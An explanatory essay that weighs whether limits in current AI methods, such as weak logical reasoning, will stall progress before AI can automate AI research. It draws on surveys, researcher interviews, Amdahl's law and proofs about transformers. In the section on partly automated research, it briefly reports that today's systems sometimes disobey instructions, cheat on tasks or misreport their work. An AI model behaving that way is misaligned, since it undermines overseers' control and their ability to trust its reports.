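# Will limits in today's AI algorithms stall progress before AI can do AI research?

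## How AI systems improve, and what AI research consists of

AI research means finding methods that make AI systems more capable, and building and testing systems that use them. Until a few years ago people did all of this work. AI systems now do some of it, and the leading companies want them to do far more. Many forecasters think that full automation would speed up AI progress enormously, since each improved system could help to produce the next. Others doubt that current methods can get that far because of algorithmic limits, which are weaknesses that come from how a system is built or trained and that more computing power alone would not remove. They think progress may stall before full automation, meaning that the growth of AI capability falls well below its earlier trend and stays there while computing power keeps growing. Judging between these views requires a rough understanding of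 how AI systems are made and what AI researchers do.

### From training to agents

Today's AI systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are adjustable numbers called weights. Its abilities come from training rather than being written by hand. The training procedure runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

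Developers train a model in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Predicting the next words of a chemistry textbook is hard without some grasp of chemistry, so the model picks up a good deal of knowledge. The resulting base model has not yet been trained to carry out requests.

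The second stage is post-training. Part of it is the same kind of training as in the first stage, on a smaller set of better chosen examples. The other part is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from people, who choose the answer they prefer, or from a program, which checks whether code passes its tests or whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Rewards from a program need no human reader, so developers can give many of them, but only on checkable tasks, meaning those whose results a program can score. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that take part in their own improvement. It finds that models trained on their own output get better where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and that the method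 degrades where they are not.

Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube". A model with a chain of thought went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected two as poor fits, and answered "coffee bean". The extra steps use more computing power every time someone runs the model. More computing power can therefore improve a model's abilities during use as well as during training.

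Chen and colleagues define an agent as a model running in a loop with tools and memory, which excludes a model that produces one answer and stops. The software around the model, called its harness or scaffolding, gives it a goal and the current state of things. The model outputs an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. For AI research, the tools would be a code editor and a cluster of chips. Because the harness is ordinary code, people or other agents can improve an agent without changing the model's weights.

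### Compute, data and algorithms

AI progress has three inputs: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a system, measured in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs had probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2025. Data is what the model learns from, which now includes text generated by other models as well as text from the internet. Algorithms are the methods, which include the design of the network, the training procedure, the way of choosing examples, and the harness (the software around the model).

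The first and the third are easy to confuse because both result in a better model. Suppose a developer has a training recipe that uses 100 units of compute and yields a model scoring 60% on some exam. The developer could use more compute, running the same recipe with 400 units, which might yield 70%. Or the developer could find a recipe that reaches 60% with only 50 units. This is algorithmic progress, which means getting the same ability with less compute. The developer can then train the same model with half the compute, or use the full 100 units on the new recipe and get a model that would have needed 200 on the old one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, likely trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions.

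Some savings spread existing abilities to more models without directly improving the best ones. In distillation, for example, developers train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student gets much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost, but somebody has to build the teacher first. Other changes in method bring out abilities that were nearly absent before. Models abruptly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

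In the toy example, an algorithmic limit is a score that the old recipe would not reach with 400 units, 4,000, or any amount that anyone could pay for. Only a new recipe would reach it. Finding new recipes also takes compute, because researchers test ideas by training models with them. According to figures that Bengio and colleagues cite, research and development accounts for most of what AI companies spend on compute. So the inputs, though listed separately, depend on one another in practice. Measurements of how fast algorithms have improved are contested.

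### What AI researchers do

"AI research" sounds like one activity. The research group Epoch AI has broken it into more than sixty. Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, but its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to be of use here: its first task is, more or less, to analyse problems and develop solutions that involve computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list for frontier AI companies and sorts it into six stages. OpenAI has since adopted the list to classify what its own researchers use agents for, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) glosses each stage in a few words. With one task for each, the stages are:

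1. Deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Someone must judge, for instance, whether a new post-training recipe deserves a full-scale run.
2. Designing, which turns an idea into a research plan or an engineering specification. A typical product is a plan for an experiment that would tell whether the idea works.
3. Building the code and the datasets, for example writing the code for a change to the network's architecture.
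4. Running things: training runs, tests, hardware, the service that customers use. Here the work includes watching a training run in progress, catching a fault and getting the run back to health.
5. Analysing what came out, such as whether the results of an experiment really confirm the hypothesis behind it.
6. Communicating findings and decisions, perhaps in a memo with the main takeaways.

The stages form a loop, since analysis feeds the next round of ideas. Some stages matter much more than others, and the time a stage takes is a poor guide to its importance. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a forerunner of the Epoch list, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Setting the direction of research took relatively little of their dedicated time but was crucial to a project's success, while writing and debugging code often took much of their time. A system that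 took over the coding could therefore remove a large share of the labour but leave the most consequential part for people to do.

Researchers call that part taste or research judgement, meaning skill at choosing promising questions, interpreting ambiguous results and abandoning dead ends. They use it mostly in the first and fifth stages, and to some extent in the second. Feedback on it is slow, because it can take a long time to learn whether a supposed improvement made models better. Epoch AI split the tasks that call for taste into especially small pieces because people disagree about them most. It rated every task on the list from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

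Any such list is limited because it describes how humans do research. AI systems might make progress in other ways, and a few of the tasks could become unnecessary. For example, agents that share their working files may not need memos. Epoch AI acknowledges this limitation. But in any research process, a person or an AI system will still have to decide what to try and judge whether it worked.

### Assistant, set tasks, automated researcher

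*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" for anything from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole process. Much of the disagreement about whether AI "does research" comes from people meaning different degrees of automation. It helps to distinguish three levels.

At the lowest level, AI is an assistant, which means a person does the work and AI speeds up parts of it. Engineers used the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 this way, asking them for short pieces of code and pasting the output into their own editors.

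At the next level, a person assigns a task and an AI agent completes it from start to finish. OpenAI calls a capable system of this sort a "research intern". It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Tasks at this level vary widely in how much they leave to the agent. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how the company's staff take on more open-ended work as they gain experience. A newcomer is told to fix a button that doesn't work. A more experienced engineer is given a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and chooses the method. An agent that can do the second kind of work is far more useful than one that can only do the first, but in both cases someone else sets the goal.

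The most senior people in Anthropic's account decide which problems are worth working on at all. A system that could do that too, along with the rest of a skilled AI researcher's work and without human help, would be an automated AI researcher in the full sense. (OpenAI uses the phrase more loosely, for a system that works under human supervision.)

How long an agent runs on its own is a poor guide to its level. An agent that works unsupervised for a week is still completing a set task if a person chose the question and wrote the scoring rule beforehand. The third level differs from the second in who chooses the question and who decides whether the answer is good.

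The dispute over whether progress will stall is about the third level, an automated AI researcher. Almost everyone accepts that AI can assist and that it can finish some set tasks. Sceptics claim that getting from there to the third level requires something that current methods don't supply. Evidence from the lower levels bears on that claim only with a further argument that whatever improves performance on set tasks will also improve the choice of tasks.

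### One number for capability

Judging whether progress is slowing requires a measure that stays usable for years. Single benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, don't last that long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one when both score 0%, or a good model from a superb one when both score 100%. It can only compare models that score between those extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly.

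A capability index gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's scores suggest how much harder the hard test is, which puts the old and new models on the same scale. With enough overlap of this kind, a statistical procedure can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty at once.

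The formula behind it, which Epoch AI publishes with the index, is an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is a slope that sets how fast scores rise as models improve. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

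The index covers only what its benchmarks measure, and those consist largely of checkable tasks, because scoring a task cheaply and repeatably requires a right answer or a test that a program can run. METR, which measures the length of task AI can complete, acknowledges in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgements. Chan and colleagues note that the benchmarks that do touch on AI research mainly cover software engineering, not generating and ranking ideas. Realistic tests are also hard to design and run, because the most important research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't see it, and the tests would need many expensive chips.

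Reinforcement learning with automatic scoring works on checkable tasks too. Developers can therefore train models hardest on the work that the index measures best, so the index may well rise faster than research judgement.

Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, even across subjects with little in common. It offers two explanations, and nobody has settled which is right. Companies may be working hard on every subject separately, for instance by buying training data for each. In that case, a rising benchmark index carries little information about abilities that nobody has found a way to train or score. Or the scores may reflect some underlying general capability, a bit like IQ in humans. In that case, a rising index is some evidence about research judgement as well, even though no benchmark in it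 tests that directly.

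## Stating the stall argument so that it can be tested

The argument that progress will stall is usually stated briefly: current AI is bad at something that AI research requires, so AI won't do AI research until people fix that weakness. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion. Let L be the algorithmic limit in question, such as poor logical reasoning or unreliability on long tasks.

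1. Systems that use current methods have limit L.
2. AI research needs the ability that L blocks.
3. More compute will not remove L.
4. People will not remove L soon.
5. So progress stalls before AI can do AI research.

Nobody can test the stall argument until L is named. A sceptic who names a new limit each time the old one is overcome may be right about the new one, but each limit already overcome is some evidence against premises 3 and 4 for the new one. The "Plateau" scenario in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), by the European think tank CFG, is easy to check because it specifies both a limit and a date. In that scenario, models still fumble basic reasoning tasks by 2026, and tests of logical reasoning can settle whether they do.

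Premise 1 is false if a system built with current methods can reliably do the task in question on problems that could not have been in its training data. A few failures by one model don't establish the premise, because it is about current methods in general.

Premise 2 is false if a system that still has L does all the work of a skilled AI researcher, but that evidence would come very late. Weaker evidence could come sooner, if a system with L completes a stage of research that sceptics expected L to block.

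A good test of premise 3 would be to compare models trained with the same recipe at increasing scale. If the errors that define L keep becoming less frequent, the premise is false. If they level off while still too frequent for research, the premise has good support. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison cleanly because companies tend to change the recipe and the amount of compute together.

Premise 4 needs a date in place of "soon", and the end of 2028 fits the laboratories' own targets. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% probability to AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year. With this date, a new method that removes L before the end of 2028 would refute the premise.

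Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. One gap is that premise 4 covers only people, and people working with AI agents might remove L. The larger gap is that capability may keep growing even if L stays and prevents AI from doing all of AI research. People improved AI for decades without an automated researcher. To conclude that progress will stall, the sceptic has to add the premise that capability growth depends on removing L, perhaps because current methods can yield few other improvements. Without that premise, the argument supports only a delay in automating AI research.

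### Obstacles that researchers have named

The eight interviews that Owen published for Epoch AI in August 2024 contain an early and careful statement of the worry. The participants named five obstacles to automating their work, and some expected the obstacle they named to shrink substantially within five years.

| Obstacle | Named it | Of these, expected substantial improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 4 | 2 |
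| Open-ended planning | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning over long inputs | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | 2 | 0 |

They worried about reliability because somebody has to check an unreliable agent's work, and the checking can take up the time that the agent saves. Unreliability also makes results ambiguous. If an agent tests a new network design and reports failure, the design may be bad, or the agent may have made a mistake in the code. A researcher who can't tell which of these happened hasn't learned anything about the design.

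The example of deep reasoning was writing low-level code for AI chips. Doing this well requires an abstraction that suits both the mathematics of deep learning and the layout of the hardware, and one participant found the reasoning of GPT-4, then a leading model, too shallow for that. Novelty was a problem because models do badly on tasks far from their training data. Some frontier methods work only at very large scale, so there are no small examples to learn from, and much of the craft of running big clusters never gets into papers.

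Two of the eight expected AI to remain a modest help with routine coding. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language instructions, and their forecast has been the closest so far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that research staff at leading companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that some delegate all their coding.

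The two pessimists' doubts are still relevant because they were only partly about what AI would be able to do. Owen asked everyone to imagine agents that could carry out well-defined experiments and fix difficult bugs. Most participants thought such agents would speed up research a great deal, but the two pessimists thought they might not. One participant argued that writing the code yourself, and noticing each decision as you make it, teaches you what to suspect when something later goes wrong. On this view, which concerns premise 2, an agent could pass every coding test and research would still move at much the same speed.

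A year later, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers similar questions for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two said more specifically that AI can produce any number of ideas but has trouble telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, while the research ideas that matter are rare exceptions.

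However, the most common answer about what might hold automation back was compute, which is not an algorithmic limit. Compute came up in eleven transcripts and data in five. A shortage of chips could slow progress badly, but it would not be evidence for premise 1.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Field and colleagues report some explanations that favor the company researchers' view and others that cast doubt on it. Company researchers have seen earlier objections fail at first hand, but they also work for firms that have to impress investors, and believers are more likely to join such firms. Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. The participants are not a representative sample, since 182 researchers were invited and ten of the 25 came through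 personal contacts and referrals.

The interviewees' answers about what would change their minds may be the most useful part of these interviews for testing the argument. The doctoral student who doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas named as a milestone an AI system proposing the next approach to post-training and showing that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights. An industry researcher wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas in a field whose papers were not in their training data. Either result would count against the stall argument with L as novelty or research judgement.

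### What "prerequisite" would have to mean

Sceptics often call the ability that L blocks a prerequisite for AI research. That may well be true for human researchers. But premise 2 is true only if an AI system can't do the research in some other way, and AI systems have options that people lack.

How much an agent's unreliability matters depends on how quickly its answers can be checked. An agent that gets a task right only 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>) of getting it right at least once in ten independent attempts. The true figure would be lower, because attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. If a program can recognise the right answer at once, the main effect of the unreliability is that the agent uses some extra compute. But checking ten attempts takes ten days if a person needs a day for each, and the task might have been quicker by hand.

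Reliability is therefore a prerequisite mainly for tasks whose results are hard to check. AI research includes some of these tasks and others that are easy to check. For example, a program can measure in minutes whether new training code runs faster, but no program can check whether a research direction deserves the next year of a team's work.

One company researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues proposed a different prerequisite for AI to improve itself. The researcher said a model has to be able to evaluate and rank its own answers, which models could not do until fairly recently. Once a model can do this, human time would stop being the main constraint. If this is right, a model's mistakes in logic matter less than whether it can catch them.

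We can test a supposed prerequisite by seeing how far systems get without it. If agents' research improves while their scores on L stay flat, L was not holding them back. If both rise, the result is harder to interpret. L could be a prerequisite, but a general improvement could also have raised both, since scores on very different benchmarks rise and fall together.

### Three orders of events

Even if L is real and compute alone won't remove it, there are three sequences of events in which it doesn't stop progress before AI can do AI research.

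*People remove the limit first.* This has happened before. In 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1 models, human researchers began training models to reason in a chain of thought, which brought further rapid gains. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a study for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes this shift. Premise 4 would look stronger if many well-funded teams worked on L for years and made no progress.

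*Partly automated research removes it.* An agent with poor research judgement can still help people find a training method that produces better judgement. People choose the direction, and agents write the code, run a hundred variants and report which ones worked. The improved model can then be used in the research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan, Winter and colleagues expect this kind of feedback even though they list many faults in today's systems, which sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misreport their work. The feedback is doubtful where good judgement is the scarce input. Extra agents help less if nobody knows which experiments are worth running, and agents still fail at much open-ended research. Evidence that partial automation comes first would be a named limit that was overcome after agents did a large part of the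 work.

*Research gets automated although the limit remains.* Here premise 2 is false, because AI research does not need what L blocks. In one version of this scenario, held by some participants in the forecasting debate, current methods can automate their own research and still not lead to general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. On this view, much of today's research consists of trying variations on known techniques, building training tasks and doing moderately hard mathematics, then seeing whether a score went up. Because the results can be checked, reinforcement learning and automated search could take over these tasks. But they would be exploring one family of methods faster, and if general intelligence lies outside that family, the search would soon exhaust what the family offers.

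That would be a stall after automation, which is nearly the opposite of what the original argument predicts. It might also be temporary, because the best tools built with the current approach could be good enough to help people find the next one.

Whether automated research speeds up or fades also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues capture this with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, progress fades even after full automation, because each improvement adds less research labour than the next one requires. At 1, progress keeps a steady pace, and above 1 it accelerates. The estimates they cite range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, with wide uncertainty. Those estimates come from years when people could introduce a new family of methods whenever an old one stopped yielding improvements, so they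 can't rule out that a family would stop yielding improvements when AI explores it alone.

### How much one slow stage costs

Suppose AI takes over most of AI research but one stage resists. The standard tool for this case is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

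Here *s* is the share of the original work that gets faster, and *k* is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose people spend 80 days of a 100-day project writing code and running experiments, and the other 20 deciding what to try and working out what the results mean. If agents do the 80 days' work 100 times faster, it takes 0.8 days. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 20.8 days, a speed-up of about 4.8 times. Infinitely fast agents would only cut the project to 20 days, a speed-up of 5 times.

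| Share of work that gets faster | Speed-up if that share goes 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 100 |

An unautomated stage therefore caps the speed-up, and the cap can be severe. But research at 4.8 times its old pace has not stalled. For a stall, something else must also be getting worse. If each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, for instance, a one-time speed-up of that size offsets a little over two doublings. Progress then returns to its old pace and keeps slowing, unless the number of researchers or the automated share keeps growing.

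The cap does constrain the boldest forecasts. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI research runs 5 times faster with a "superhuman coder", 25 times faster with a "superhuman AI researcher" and 250 times faster at the stage after that. Newman (2025) objects in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that speed-ups this large require nearly every activity in AI research to get faster, including data collection and the design of tests in fields where quality is a matter of opinion. By the formula, at most 4% of the original work can stay at human speed in a 25-fold speed-up, and at most 0.4% in a 250-fold speed-up.

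The scenario's reply is that Amdahl's law treats the amount of work as fixed, while a better researcher needs to do less of it. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up. Amdahl's law then caps the overall speedup at a factor of 2. But if AI picks experiments that are each three times as informative, a third as many are enough, and progress at least triples. Newman answers that research has too many different parts for a gain in one to make up for all the others, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably learn long after it learns to run them.

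The second point is stronger because it concerns timing. Choosing experiments very well would lift the cap, but doing so is a form of research judgement, so it can't help while research judgement is the limit. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman admits misreading what the scenario meant by a superhuman AI researcher, but still finds the largest speed-ups hard to accept. A system that by definition does everything a top researcher does would leave little work to be done at human speed, so the dispute shifts to how long it would take to develop such a system.

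Some delays don't depend on how capable the researcher is. The longest training runs can take three months or more, and even a better researcher has to wait for them or find a way around them. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that empirical data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks will slow the rest.

### A stall or a slower rise

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two disappointing futures and describe both in terms of AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI completes at a given success rate. In "Progress Stalls", the horizon levels off at double its 2025 length, and AI completes software tasks of about four hours more than half the time. In "Progress Slows", the horizon keeps growing but each doubling takes 30% longer, and AI reaches two-day software tasks by mid-2030.

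Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with historical comparisons. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. The discovery of new antibiotics slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had found the ones that were easy to find with existing methods. Hobbs and colleagues consider both futures plausible and give no probabilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes trajectories in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stops.

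A plateau at double the 2025 level now looks wrong. By September 2026, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. A later plateau remains possible, and recognising one takes a rule fixed in advance. No standard rule exists, so the thresholds here are a working choice:

- **Stall:** for at least two years, the best models' scores on a capability index rise at less than a quarter of their earlier yearly rate, while the compute behind the largest training runs keeps growing at half its earlier rate or more.
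- **Slower rise:** over the same period and under the same condition on compute, scores rise at between a quarter and three quarters of the earlier rate.

If an index had been gaining 16 points a year, a gain of fewer than 4 points a year would count as a stall, and a gain of 4 to 12 as a slower rise. For time horizons, which grow by doubling, the comparison is between doublings per year. The two-year minimum keeps an ordinary gap between model generations from counting as a stall. The condition on compute is needed because a collapse in investment would also flatten the curve, but would be little evidence about algorithms. Hobbs and colleagues count such a collapse as one route to their stall scenario, but it has to be kept separate for the present question.

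A slower rise can turn into a stall. Suppose the time horizon doubles in seven months, roughly its pace up to 2025, and every later doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The first four doublings then take about 43 months, long enough for six at the old pace, which counts as a slower rise. The seventh doubling takes 34 months, nearly five times as long as the first, and by then the curve meets the criterion for a stall. Two years of data might show the slowdown clearly without showing where it will end.

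Public scores could also mislead. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use. If they do, scores for the best public models could stall while the best private models keep improving, and only the companies' own figures would show that improvement.

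## Checking whether logical reasoning is still the limit

For several years, sceptics had good evidence that poor logical reasoning was the limit. Language models failed at long multiplication, at school word problems with one irrelevant detail added, and at puzzles that can be solved by a method only a few lines long. Researchers also proved mathematically that the networks behind these models can't do certain kinds of step-by-step reasoning in a single pass, however long they are trained.

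### Why weak reasoning looked built in

Nearly all language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one token at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed stack of perhaps a hundred layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel but has to wait for the layer below it. The number of layers, which is the same for hard and easy questions, therefore limits how many steps the network can compute in sequence before it has to produce a token.

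Logical reasoning can run into this limit quickly. Suppose a network must determine whether Z follows from a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B are true, then C is true". One layer could apply every rule whose conditions already hold, but rules that depend on those conclusions can only be applied in a later layer. If the chain from the facts to Z is 500 rules long, a network of 100 layers that works this way would get through only a fifth of the chain.

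Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that no shortcut works in general if a standard conjecture holds. They showed that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. Such a circuit consists of simple gates, each of which checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on, and the longest path through the gates stays the same length however long the input gets. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that these circuits can solve TC<sup>0</sup>. Most of them believe that chaining rules, solving systems of linear equations and many kinds of planning lie outside it. If they are right, no setting of the weights lets a transformer solve these problems perfectly at every size in one pass.

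This looked like strong support for premise 3 of the stall argument, that more compute will not remove the limit, because a bigger network trained on more text still has a fixed number of layers. The main strength of transformers is that so much of their work runs in parallel, which makes them practical to train at huge scale. Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that the weakness comes with this parallelism, so any other design that ran as much in parallel would probably have similar limits.

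They also pointed out two gaps in the result. It applies only to inputs that are long enough, so a real transformer may still handle the cases that come up in practice. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output before continuing, which is how people normally use language models.

The gap about earlier output turned out to matter a great deal. When a model writes a chain of thought, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass through the layers. In the example with rules, the model can write "C is true" and use that line to derive the next conclusion, so a chain of 500 rules takes 500 lines and no extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that how much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers an input of length *n*.

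| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About log *n* | Hardly more, and nobody has found a concrete problem where this helps |
| About *n* | Also anything a finite-state machine can do, meaning a device with a fixed number of internal states, such as a turnstile |
| A polynomial in *n*, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup> | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

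Behind the lower rows is a simple relation:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, solves in about *t(n)* steps. The right side is the set of problems that some transformer solves after writing *t(n)* tokens. The proof builds a transformer that imitates the machine, writing one token per step. To read a memory cell, the transformer looks back through its tokens for the last write to that cell.

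The construction uses slightly idealised transformers and proves only that suitable weights exist, which training may not find. With those caveats, the findings still hold. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC<sup>0</sup>, while a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine.

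Weak reasoning was therefore an algorithmic limit in the strict sense that a larger training run would not have removed it, at least for models that answer immediately. People removed it by having models write out their reasoning before they answer, which barely changed the network's design.

### Multiplication, kiwis and puzzles

A model that could in principle reason through a long chain may still do it badly. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) tested models on multiplication, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, and a problem solved by combining solutions to smaller problems. The paper represented each task as a graph of intermediate results, with arrows from each result to those that depend on it. GPT-4 became less accurate as the graphs got deeper. It correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time.

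Dziri and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on multiplication problems up to a certain size. In one version, the training examples included every intermediate step. The trained model did almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes used in training, but failed on larger ones. A child who has learned long multiplication can use it on larger numbers, though slowly. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to pieces from their training data, and had not learned the general procedure.

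This failure came from training rather than from the limit that Merrill and Sabharwal analysed. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply two numbers, so their proof doesn't rule out multiplication by transformers, even in a single pass. Training had not found weights that do it, but better training might.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Apple, October 2024) tested for the same weakness in school mathematics. It turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark of word problems into templates, so that a program could swap in new names and numbers. A model that understands a question should do equally well on every version. Most of the roughly 25 models tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that their training data included the originals or something close to them.

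Then the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Extra sentences like this one cut accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. The drop for o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length, was 17.5 points, which was still a bad result on school arithmetic but already much smaller than the worst drop.

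The best-known test is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025), which used four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps, for example by adding a disk or a passenger. It compared pairs of models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, that differed mainly in whether they had been through reinforcement learning for long chains of thought. On easy puzzles, the models without this training did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero.

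Two further findings suggested that the length of the puzzles did not fully explain the collapse. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models collapsed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. The models also collapsed at about the same point on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt contained the full procedure for solving it and they only had to carry it out.

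### What a long puzzle measures

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk across, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each added disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

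Suppose a model has learned this procedure perfectly but slips on one move in a thousand. Its chance of writing all 1,023 moves without a mistake is 0.999<sup>1023</sup>, or about 36%. If it uses the same logic but slips on one move in ten thousand, the chance is about 90%.

| Disks | Moves | Clean run at 99.9% per move | Clean run at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
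| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

A steady error rate is thus enough to make scores fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero as a few disks are added, even if the model's understanding stays the same. On a graph, the drop looks like the model reaching the limit of its understanding.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, makes the related objection that the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, and that a very long answer can hit the limit on a model's output before it hits any limit on reasoning. When the models could answer with a short program that prints the moves, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The reply also reports that Apple's river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of passengers and a boat for three have no solution, so Apple's scoring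 program had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that can't be solved.

The reply is convincing about the Tower of Hanoi. One of the reasoning models Apple tested typically got about 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle before its first mistake, which implies an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, the chance of making all 1,023 moves without a mistake is about 3 in 100,000, so we should expect a score of zero.

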